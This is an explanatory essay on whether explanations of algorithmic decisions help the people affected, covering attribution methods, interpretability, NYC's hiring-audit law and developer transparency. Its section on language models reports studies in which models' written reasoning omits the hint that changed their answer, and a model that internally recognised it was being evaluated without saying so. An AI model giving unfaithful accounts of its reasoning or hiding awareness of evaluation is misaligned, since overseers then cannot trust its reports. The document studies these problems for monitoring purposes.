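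The general theorem is that for reasonably flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, no way of reading these attributions is guaranteed to predict the effect of changing a factor better than guessing. In the terms used for medical tests, worst-case sensitivity and specificity can never add up to more than 1, which a coin flip already achieves. The proof shows that for any attribution and any behaviour on cases close to the applicant's, some model has both. Ethnicity can therefore have a share of zero even when the model responds strongly to it.

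This is a worst-case result, and banks do not choose their models to defeat explanation methods, so a network trained on real data might behave better than the theorem requires. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, some of tables and some of images. For 20 examples per dataset, they moved one input at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and reran the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both on whether raising an input would raise the output and on whether the input mattered. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour close to the example sometimes did better on tables, but every method was near chance on images.

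The result does not apply to scorecards and other linear models, for which most attribution methods give correct answers. Nor does it rule out the crude alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. To learn whether a higher income would help the applicant, the bank can change the income in her file and rerun the model. She usually cannot do this herself because she has no access to the model.

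### When a language model explains itself

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write their own explanations. Many now produce a chain of thought, a series of written steps, before they answer. Researchers have found many cases in which the chain of thought leaves out the factor that changed the answer, even though it reads like a record of how the model reached that answer.

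The standard way to test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful is to give it a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint, such as a comment that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B and its reasoning never mentions the comment, the reasoning is unfaithful. In experiments by Chen and colleagues in 2025, models trained to reason at length often acknowledged such hints less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

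Reasoning models still explain themselves more faithfully than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests in which three of them, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. Those tests used only hints that appealed to the user's opinion, and all three models are now old.

Other researchers alter the model's written reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several methods, such as asking for an answer before the reasoning or replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same with filler, the model did not need the written steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into the reasoning and tracks their effect on what follows. It finds that task difficulty affects how much the written reasoning influences the result. *Legibility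 is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, but models may continue writing long after they have settled on an answer.

This probably makes written reasoning more trustworthy for a long calculation than for a quick judgement. If a bank asked a language model whether an applicant "seems reliable", the model could reach an answer at once, and the reasons it then wrote might not have influenced that answer.

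*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) distinguishes between giving reasons that played no part in a model's answer and leaving out reasons that did. Hint experiments detect omitted reasons. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test that can detect false reasons. The researcher changes the part of the prompt that the model's reasoning gave as decisive and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. If a model refuses a loan "because of short residence" and still refuses when the file shows 20 years at one address, short residence was not the deciding reason. Developers can also train models to pass this test, which may improve faithfulness.

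More capable models may not be easier to read. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also study a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, instead of what it writes. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms completely, by breaking networks into parts that people can interpret and describing how the parts work together. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey, a member of the team, explained that its focus had moved to work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that written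 reasoning may become less useful for catching problems, so tools that directly inspect activations are more urgent. Another is that people investigating recent misbehaviour by AI systems, including attacks on real computer systems, often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must have carried information about the activation. Anthropic used the method when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was being evaluated although its written output did not mention this.

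But the training rewards accurate rebuilding of the activation and does not directly reward faithful descriptions. A description could include false details and still contain enough truth to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods, which are available to a safety team but not to a member of the public.

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues, described a similar change of direction by Google DeepMind's team, away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models. Some researchers still pursue that goal. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks tangle unrelated concepts together, and that people can now understand most individual neurons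 even in models with trillions of adjustable numbers. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is not yet enough to give an applicant a reason she can use.

### Where explanation methods earn their place

These methods are easiest to justify for debugging. Suppose an engineer has a model that detects disease in X-rays, and an attribution map assigns a large share of a prediction to a hospital's watermark. She can remove the watermark and rerun the model to find out whether the model was relying on it. The map may be wrong, as the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues suggest it often will be, but a false lead wastes only an afternoon. Similarly, if an attribution method traced the refusal of well-paid applicants to low income, a bank could find a coding error that treats monthly incomes as annual ones.

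Afroogh and colleagues are mostly hostile to after-the-fact explanations, but they accept that these have helped developers with debugging. Developers can check an explanation against the model, but the refused applicant can't, and a misleading one may lead her to spend a year paying off the wrong debt. People also tend to respond to explanations whether or not they are sound, which makes a bad one more harmful.

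Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts test and certify a system than explain it to its users. They point out that doctors have safely prescribed acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades without fully understanding how it works, because trials show that it works. This is a good argument for publishing test results, but those results wouldn't help someone like CK, the Austrian woman whom a phone company turned down. She could not have learned from a low average error rate what the firm had done with her data.

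The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that organisations should use readable models for decisions with serious consequences, instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box everywhere would itself be a readable model that could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its reader usually can't tell where. Afroogh and colleagues add that these simplified explanations tend to be least accurate near the line between approval and refusal, where the close cases are.

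An approximate explanation can still be useful. Rudin's argument depends more on a second claim, that a readable model often predicts about as well as a complex one when the data come in meaningful columns, as they do in loan files and in many criminal records and medical charts. Lundberg and Lee wrote in 2017 that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Both claims can be true, because many of those datasets consist of images, sound or text, for which nobody has a readable model that performs comparably. Rudin's advice therefore suits credit scoring much better than reading X-rays, and it can't be applied to a chatbot.

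A lender can find out whether it applies by building both kinds of model and testing them on the same past borrowers. Suppose that, of every 1,000 people who repaid, the neural network would have wrongly refused 50 and the scorecard 52. The scorecard does slightly worse, but each of those 52 people could have seen which points they were missing and checked them for mistakes. If the figures were 50 and 150, the case for the scorecard would be much weaker, because most of the extra 100 people would have no mistake to find.

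## Whether the information gets published

A readable scorecard or a table of test results can help a refused applicant only if the organisation that holds it lets someone else see it. The best-studied attempt to require this by law is New York City's Local Law 144, which governs software used in hiring and promotion. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to make employers commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Researchers have since found that employers publish very little, but that it is hard to tell how often not publishing breaks the law.

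### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to any "automated employment decision tool". Roughly, this means software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or classify people and that substantially helps an employer choose among them. The law includes screening, so it can cover a program that sorts CVs even when a manager makes the final choice. It doesn't cover a program that searches a database for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't applied yet.

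The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) sets out what employers must do. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must put a summary of the results on its website or link to one. At least 10 business days before using the tool, the employer must also notify applicants who live in the city and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, such as one for a disability. But the employer doesn't have to offer everyone a human reviewer, so an applicant who dislikes the tool may have to apply elsewhere.

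Local Law 144 allows an employer to keep using a tool whose audit suggests discrimination, although federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply. Local Law 144 depends on other people reading the audit results and reacting to them.

### How auditors compute the impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

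Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 100 of the men and 45 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 0.9. US agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Auditors repeat the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

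Some tools give each applicant a score without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, the score that half of all applicants exceed. This can hide a large disparity. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men and 5 are women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

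The ratio also doesn't show whether the scores predict who will do the job well. For this reason, one commenter in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that an audit based only on impact ratios would probably mislead.

### How employers decide whether they are covered

The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) limits this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, had objected in its *Comments on NYC AEDT proposed rules* (2022) that DCWP's proposed interpretation was narrower than the law itself.

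Under the final rule, two employers can buy identical software and have different duties. Suppose both use the same tool to score applicants, then combine the score with an interview and references:

| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the tool's score | 50% | 40% |
| Weight of the interview | 30% | 40% |
| Weight of the references | 20% | 20% |
| Does the law apply? | Yes | No |

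At Employer B, the score and the interview count equally, so the rule does not apply unless B also uses the score to overrule other conclusions. Someone who applies to both companies could get the same score from the same model, but only A would have to publish an audit.

This is partly reasonable, because a score that counts for little can do less damage, and the rule gives employers a reason to rely on software less. But the weights are internal to the employer and often informal, and a recruiter may defer to a score that officially counts for 40%. The employer also decides for itself whether its use of the software meets the threshold, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge that decision.

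### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

Four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues checked what employers had published. They trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audit reports and notices the way a job seeker would. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. Most of the employers came from a list of organisations that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

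Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted reports and 12 had posted notices. The notice count is probably too low, because an employer may email its notice, and the students did not apply for jobs.

The data can't show that the roughly 95% of employers for which students found no report were ignoring the law, because the possible explanations look the same from outside. Such an employer may not use this kind of tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may have posted its report where a student couldn't find it. It may also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have a finished audit that it prefers to keep private.

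Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an investigator finds no report and cannot tell whether the law required one. With 18 reports from 391 employers, the share complying with the duty to publish could be anywhere from 5%, if the law covered all 391, to 100%, if it covered only those 18.

The researchers contacted the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. All 23 could well be right, but no outsider can check. One employer said that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply with the law. Another posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered, so a published audit doesn't prove that the law applied.

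Even published documents were hard to find. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often ran out of time. Employers put the documents in website footers, lists of frequently asked questions and drop-down menus, among privacy policies and diversity statements. The researchers judged that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

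### What the published audits leave out

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, because many reports covered several tools or positions. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening, though much of it would not count under the city's rule.

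The law plainly requires some of the missing information. For 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer first used the tool. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, although a tool still in use needs a new audit every year. Some employers and auditors erased the previous report by posting the new one at the same address.

Other gaps are lawful because auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues studied, 20% of impact ratios were missing for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups. The rule prevents meaningless percentages based on a handful of people, but it also means that people in the smallest groups can't learn from the audit how the tool treats them.

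Missing data on race and sex cause more trouble. Many applicants don't state either, the city forbids auditors to guess, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Suppose that, besides the 200 men and 100 women in the earlier example, another 50 people applied without stating their sex, and that all 50 were women. If the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would fall to 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. If it advanced them all, the ratio would rise to about 1.27, in women's favour. The reported 0.9 is therefore compatible with a serious disparity in either direction.

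Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that gave enough information. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this is unlikely. If the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

An audit may also reveal little about the employer that posts it. The city lets an auditor pool data from several employers who use the same tool, and an employer using the tool for the first time can rely entirely on data about other companies' applicants. Reports on tools from HireVue, which sells interview software, seemed to contain identical results at several employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer. When real data are scarce, auditors can use test data, for which DCWP set no requirements. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function.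 Random scores favour nobody, so an audit based on them reveals nothing about the tool.

### Why an employer might stay silent

Employers had practical objections from the start. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), NYC Rules' collection of comments on the city's draft rules, includes one from a healthcare system that reported receiving 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, or about 29 for each job. It said it could not process them effectively without data analytics, and that waiting 10 business days to use its software would prolong staff shortages and harm patients. DCWP later met much of this concern by clarifying that an employer can post one general notice on its website and start using the tool 10 business days afterwards, whatever jobs it advertises later.

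Most employers also rent their software and have no access to the data and code behind it. The law still requires the employer, not the vendor, to get an audit, partly because a city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. An employer that is willing to comply can therefore struggle to give its auditor the necessary information.

Fear of lawsuits gives employers a stronger reason not to publish. The law requires them to calculate and publish the figures a discrimination lawyer would want, and it offers no protection if those figures are used against them. The city's penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 over a year. They argue that a federal or private discrimination case could cost much more.

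Whether silence is cheaper for an employer depends more on the chance of having to pay than on the sums involved. The city's maximum penalty for a year is more than the $365,000 that a tutoring company paid in 2023 in the first federal settlement over biased hiring software. Suppose an audit finds an impact ratio of 0.7, and publishing it adds a 10% chance of a claim that would cost $1 million. The expected cost of publishing is $100,000. If the city has a 2% chance of catching a silent employer and imposing the maximum penalty, the expected cost of silence is about $11,000. On these illustrative figures, the city would have to catch more than about 18% of silent employers for publishing to be cheaper.

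Some evidence suggests that employers reason this way. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. In the reports Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but it may have done so because it stopped using the tool. It did not answer the researchers' questions.

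But some employers publish low impact ratios despite the fear of liability. In the larger collection, 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because each audit contains many ratios and a few low ones can be spread over a large share of the audits. Public audits probably make hiring software look fairer than it is, but nobody outside the employers and their auditors can say by how much.

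### How the city enforced the law

DCWP had its own reasons for doing little. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and had not received a significant number of complaints. She said it had consulted the city's technology office on the rules, held discussions with employers and civil rights groups, and taken an "education-first approach".

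Null compliance would produce few complaints whether or not employers obey the law, because someone who never receives a notice does not know that a tool scored her and so has nothing to complain about. The city also made complaining difficult. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller's staff had called the city's 311 helpline posing as complainants, and 75% of these calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes one case in which the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and so would gain from stricter enforcement.

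DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, the data and the posting of results. One company could account for several potential violations, so the figure does not mean that 17 of the 32 broke the law. A more important limitation is that the city took its list from researchers' collections of employers that had already published audits, so this review could not have caught an employer that published nothing.

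DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including clearer instructions for complaints, closer reviews of audits and more help from the technology office. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violators that nobody had complained about, the steps that would have addressed null compliance most directly. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it can, so the agency's passivity seems to have been at least partly a choice.

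The city's approach changed in 2026, at least in general terms. Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner early in the year, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave the agency more money, staff and technical expertise. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, names algorithmic decisions as one of Levine's early priorities and advises employers to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also ordered a public study of how such tools affect employees.

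It is less clear that enforcement of Local Law 144 has changed. In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described tighter enforcement as something that could happen if DCWP followed the Comptroller's recommendations. That month, DCWP's own page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still said that enforcement "will begin" on 5 July 2023. More inspectors could check more reports, but unless the rule changes, employers would still decide whether they have to publish one.

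Wright and colleagues would remove most of that discretion by covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the city before using a tool, and would have the city keep all audits in one public database. With both changes, an inspector who found a scoring tool in use could look up its audit, and a missing entry would be a violation. But employers who barely glance at a score would also have to pay for an audit, and those with a low impact ratio would still have reason to fear publishing it unless lawmakers also gave them some protection.

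Other states have so far required less. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires only notices, not audits. Connecticut legislators dropped an earlier provision that would have made employers state the main reasons for a decision against someone. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify workers about AI, but it has postponed the rules on how they must do so.

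### What developers of large models publish

Companies that build large language models have even more freedom over what they publish, because much of it is voluntary. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores what each developer discloses on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover what went into the model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself (such as its capabilities and risks), and what happens after release (such as who uses it and with what effects).

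The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition by Wan, Klyman and colleagues. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Developers disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. A model card can describe test results at length and omit all of this.

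The average scores of 58 and 40 are not directly comparable because the 2025 edition added new indicators, including some on how developers acquire data and monitor use, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. A harder test with different participants would lower the average even if no company had changed its behaviour. However, Meta and the French developer Mistral were scored in both years and still fell sharply, Meta from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The new indicators are unlikely to explain all of those declines.

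For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked developers to submit reports on themselves, and the average developer released information on 16.6 indicators that had not been public before. Without those disclosures, the average score would have been about 41. Much of the rise in 2024 therefore came from researchers asking for information, which suggests that developers had been withholding some things they could easily have revealed.

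Critics have questioned whether the index measures transparency at all. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), by researchers from the non-profit group EleutherAI and elsewhere, argued that many indicators reward the practices of companies with commercial products, such as having detailed usage policies. In the first edition, Meta's Llama 2 scored 54 and BLOOMZ, a model from an open research project, scored 53. Yet Meta had not disclosed what data it trained Llama 2 on, while the makers of BLOOMZ had documented theirs in detail. The total score gives a missing usage policy the same weight as a secret dataset. The scores for separate topics are therefore more informative than the ranking, and they support the critics' view that developers are most secretive about training data.

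OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and computing power from its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. Such details could help rivals copy the model's design, and some could help people misuse it. Developers also face copyright claims over training data, and a published list of sources could be used as evidence against them. These reasons fit some omissions better than others. For example, a rival or an attacker would probably gain little from knowing how many people use a model for medical advice.

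When the law doesn't require a developer to publish something, the main penalty for refusing is a bad reputation, and even that seems weak. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, scored in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but see little to gain from a high one. If so, the index can discourage the worst secrecy without getting the largest developers to publish what they most want to withhold.

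## Who the explanation is for

A public, accurate and complete document can still be useless to the person who opens it, because readers differ in why they want an explanation, what they already know, and what they can do with the answer. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, imagine a self-driving car that drives into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. Its developer wants to know how the software interpreted its inputs, in order to improve it. The passenger wants to know that the car hit the wall to spare someone's life. A court wants to trace the rules behind the manoeuvre to decide who is responsible for the damage.

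### Five readers of one refusal

Suppose the bank's system has the coding error described earlier. An applicant earns €2,500 a month, but the system scores her as someone who earns €2,500 a year, and the bank refuses her loan. At least five people might want an explanation:

| Reader | Purpose | Already knows | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find and fix faults | The code and the data | Change the model |
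| Loan officer | Decide whether to trust the score | Lending and the bank's rules | Overrule the refusal, if the bank allows it |
| Applicant | Get the loan or dispute the refusal | Her own finances | Correct her data, complain or go elsewhere |
| Regulator | Check that the bank obeys the law | The law and how other banks behave | Demand records and order changes |
| Journalist | Find out whether the bank is harming people | What other applicants have reported | Publish |

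A feature attribution that identified low income as the cause could help the developer find the error, but the applicant would probably conclude that she needed to earn more. If the letter also gave the annual income the system had used, €2,500, she would see the mistake at once, and so would a loan officer who had her payslip. That figure would help readers with very different knowledge, so the bank would not have to write a separate explanation for each.

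But the regulator couldn't tell from the number how many other people the error had affected, or how long the bank had known about it. A journalist who saw one such letter might take it for a typing mistake, and would need to see several before suspecting the system. Auditors generally need evidence about a whole system over time, as *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) notes, while end-users may want reasons for a single decision.

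*GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, notes that an expert may ask whether a prediction fits what people in the field already know. Professionals also have to pass explanations on to others. Finance staff are often good with numbers but aren't AI specialists, and *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that they need explanations they can put in a note to a supervisor or use to answer a regulator's question.

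Job titles hide some of these differences. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett et al., 2018) distinguishes six roles around a machine learning system. In its loan example, the employee who talks to the applicant only passes on the decision, because more senior staff have set the rules that turn a score into a refusal. An explanation meant to help that employee use her judgement is wasted if the bank does not let her use it. The six roles also include the people whose data trained the model, such as past borrowers, who may not know that the bank used their records. If one of them has the data deleted, a neural network trained on it will behave the same until someone retrains it.

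Readers' goals can also clash. The applicant wants to know how to lower her risk score, while the lender may worry that she will game it if she understands it too well. This worry is more reasonable for some factors than for others. She might lie about when she moved, but if the letter leads her to pay off her debts, she becomes a better borrower.

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) objects to sorting readers by role, or along a single scale from novice to expert. It proposes describing what a person knows separately from what that person needs. Knowledge can come from study, from using tools or from experience, and it can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider society. The applicant may know nothing about machine learning, but she knows why she moved house, and nobody at the bank does. A campaigner who knows the history of redlining,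 the practice by which US lenders avoided Black neighbourhoods, may realise that postcode is standing in for race sooner than the engineer who built the model.

Affected people often ask about things other than the model. For *Information That Matters* (2024), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues interviewed 24 people recruited through a job agency and an apartment complex where mainly retirees live. Each had to decide whether to adopt one of two systems, an algorithm that predicts people's employment prospects or a health wristband for older people, and could question a researcher about it in two 15-minute sessions. Participants who saw high risks asked why anyone wanted to deploy the system, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it worked. If the refused applicant suspects that the bank brought in its system to cut staff, she can't find out whether she is right from a list of the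 factors behind her score.

### What users, builders and policymakers want

Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, compared three groups of readers. Between October 2025 and April 2026 they surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI (systems that produce text or images, such as chatbots), 94 builders, who develop AI or put it into products, and 56 policymakers, who work on AI regulation or advise on it. The end-users operate these tools themselves, unlike a loan applicant who never uses the bank's system.

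The survey covered 13 features. Six of them help people while they use the system: a label on AI output, a plain-language explanation, a confidence indicator, stated limits on use, sources, and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. The other seven concern how companies build and govern the system: information about training data, public documentation, reports on social and environmental impact, independent audits, benchmarks, privacy information, and a way to seek redress.

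Respondents rated how important each feature was and said whether a tool they used provided it. Smith and colleagues converted the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, then subtracted the percentage of people who said the feature was available. If people rate a feature 4 out of 5, which converts to 75, and half of them say their tool has it, the gap is 25 points.

| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
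|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance (0–100) | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Average availability | 46.9% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| Average gap, as given in the main text | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Average gap, as given in a figure note | 35.6 | 19.4 | 23.0 |
| Say current practice meets their needs "very well" | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

The two sets of gaps differ slightly, but end-users have the largest gap and builders the smallest in both.

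These results complicate the case for writing a different explanation for each group, because the groups wanted much the same things. Accuracy and privacy were the top two concerns in all three groups when people chose what mattered most in using AI tools. Average importance differed by less than two points between groups, while availability differed by about 18. The gap between importance and availability is therefore larger for end-users almost entirely because less of what they want is available to them.

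Privacy information shows how this can happen. About 80% of builders said their tools provided it, compared with 66% of end-users. Companies usually put it in privacy policies and settings menus, and Smith and colleagues suggest that builders are better at finding and interpreting it there. Putting this information where users will see it, in words they know, might help more than writing something new. But this wouldn't work for every feature. The gap for confidence indicators was 55 points for end-users and about 30 for each of the other groups, so many people with technical knowledge couldn't find them either.

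The groups may agree less than the ratings suggest. Respondents gave up nothing by calling a feature important, and every feature averaged about 4 out of 5 or more in every group. Everyone also rated the same list. Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, instead asked 71 people who develop or use language models to describe their work and concerns. The needs that came up varied with people's roles, prior knowledge and collaborators. Some people who deployed AI systems did not know what harms the systems could cause, so they could not ask for information about those harms. The people who rated the list may therefore agree on the importance of features they would never have thought to request.

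Smith and colleagues also ran a harder test, using scenarios in which people could pick only three features. Everyone began with a chatbot's answer about the location of the magnetic north pole. All three groups mostly chose sources, explanations and confidence indicators, although end-users chose sources more often than the other two groups did. Each group then received its own scenario. In the end-users' scenario, which involved a headache that had lasted more than four hours, the share choosing stated limits on use rose from 12% to 44%.

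The wording of the statements of limits may explain part of this increase. In the north pole scenario, the statement warned against using the system for final academic claims, which hardly mattered to someone asking a simple question. In the headache scenario, it told people to consult a medical professional. Still, it makes sense that people care more about knowing a tool's limits when a mistake could hurt them.

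Builders had to choose a model for a new product, and the share who picked at least one governance feature rose from 56% to 77%. The share did not rise among policymakers, perhaps because they still had to judge a chatbot's answer in their scenario. This suggests that a reader's task matters at least as much as the reader's job, which fits the argument by Suresh and colleagues. But the survey can't separate the two, because each group saw only its own scenario.

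The sample also has limits. The researchers recruited 290 respondents through Prolific, a paid survey platform, and 110 through professional networks. About two-thirds lived in the United States or South Africa, all spoke English, and only 12 lived in what the survey classified as low- and middle-income countries. The main text and the appendix are inconsistent about whether most builders came from Prolific or from the researchers' contacts, which matters because people who know transparency researchers are probably more likely than other builders to have heard of system cards.

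The survey also measured availability by what people believed their tools provided, and the calculation leaves out anyone who didn't know. For independent audits, 121 people didn't know. If half of the other 279 had said yes, availability would come out at 50%, even though only about 35% of all respondents had said yes. The survey is therefore only a rough measure of what reaches people, and it probably overstates the availability of features that few of them have heard of.

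Smith and colleagues warn against treating the shared goals as support for a uniform standard, and against using end-users' ignorance of system cards as an excuse to publish less. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) proposes keeping one body of evidence and giving engineers, decision-makers and community members separate views of it, each linked to that evidence. This arrangement would fit most of Smith and colleagues' results, but that doesn't settle whether a legal standard could require it.

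### Readers who look for faults

Even when information is put where people will see it, somebody has to want to check it. In *Transparent to whom*, Jakko Kemper and Daan Kolkman argue that algorithms become accountable only when they have a critical audience, meaning people with the knowledge, time and inclination to question them. Their main example is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions that anyone could inspect. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation, and felt that people were less inclined to dispute the results because the model was open. This is only their impression, but if it was right, openness made people trust the model more even though very few had checked it.

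Readers who are both qualified and independent can be hard to find. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British government pensions model, and understood it well because it used a model of the same type. Kemper and Kolkman think the office was therefore unlikely to question whether this was the right type of model. Even people who worked on Pensim2 every day did not understand all of it. One developer knew how the model applied certain parameters but not how anyone had arrived at them.

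Heartbleed, a flaw in ordinary software, is probably the best-known example of public information that nobody used. The mistake entered the code of OpenSSL in 2011. Hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on this free software for security, and the flaw let attackers read data from a server's memory. Anyone could inspect the code, many businesses had a strong interest in its safety, and everyone agreed on what it should do. Yet, as danah boyd (2016) points out in *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, about two and a half years passed before anyone identified the problem.

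boyd concludes that publishing complex code does very little for accountability. Heartbleed seems to support a narrower conclusion. Thousands of computer scientists worked with OpenSSL, but using software is different from searching it for flaws, so the code had a huge audience and not much of a critical one. Publication was still worth something, because once the flaw was known, outsiders could confirm it and check the repair for themselves.

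A bank's model would be harder to check than OpenSSL, because people disagree about what counts as a fair refusal. Its critics would also need data. boyd notes that people can learn little from the code behind Facebook's News Feed without users' data, which the company could not release without violating their privacy. For systems like these, the critical audience may have to be an auditor or regulator with confidential access. Critics can also fail even when they are right, as Robodebt's critics did for years because the government ignored them.

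### Algorithm registers and their publics

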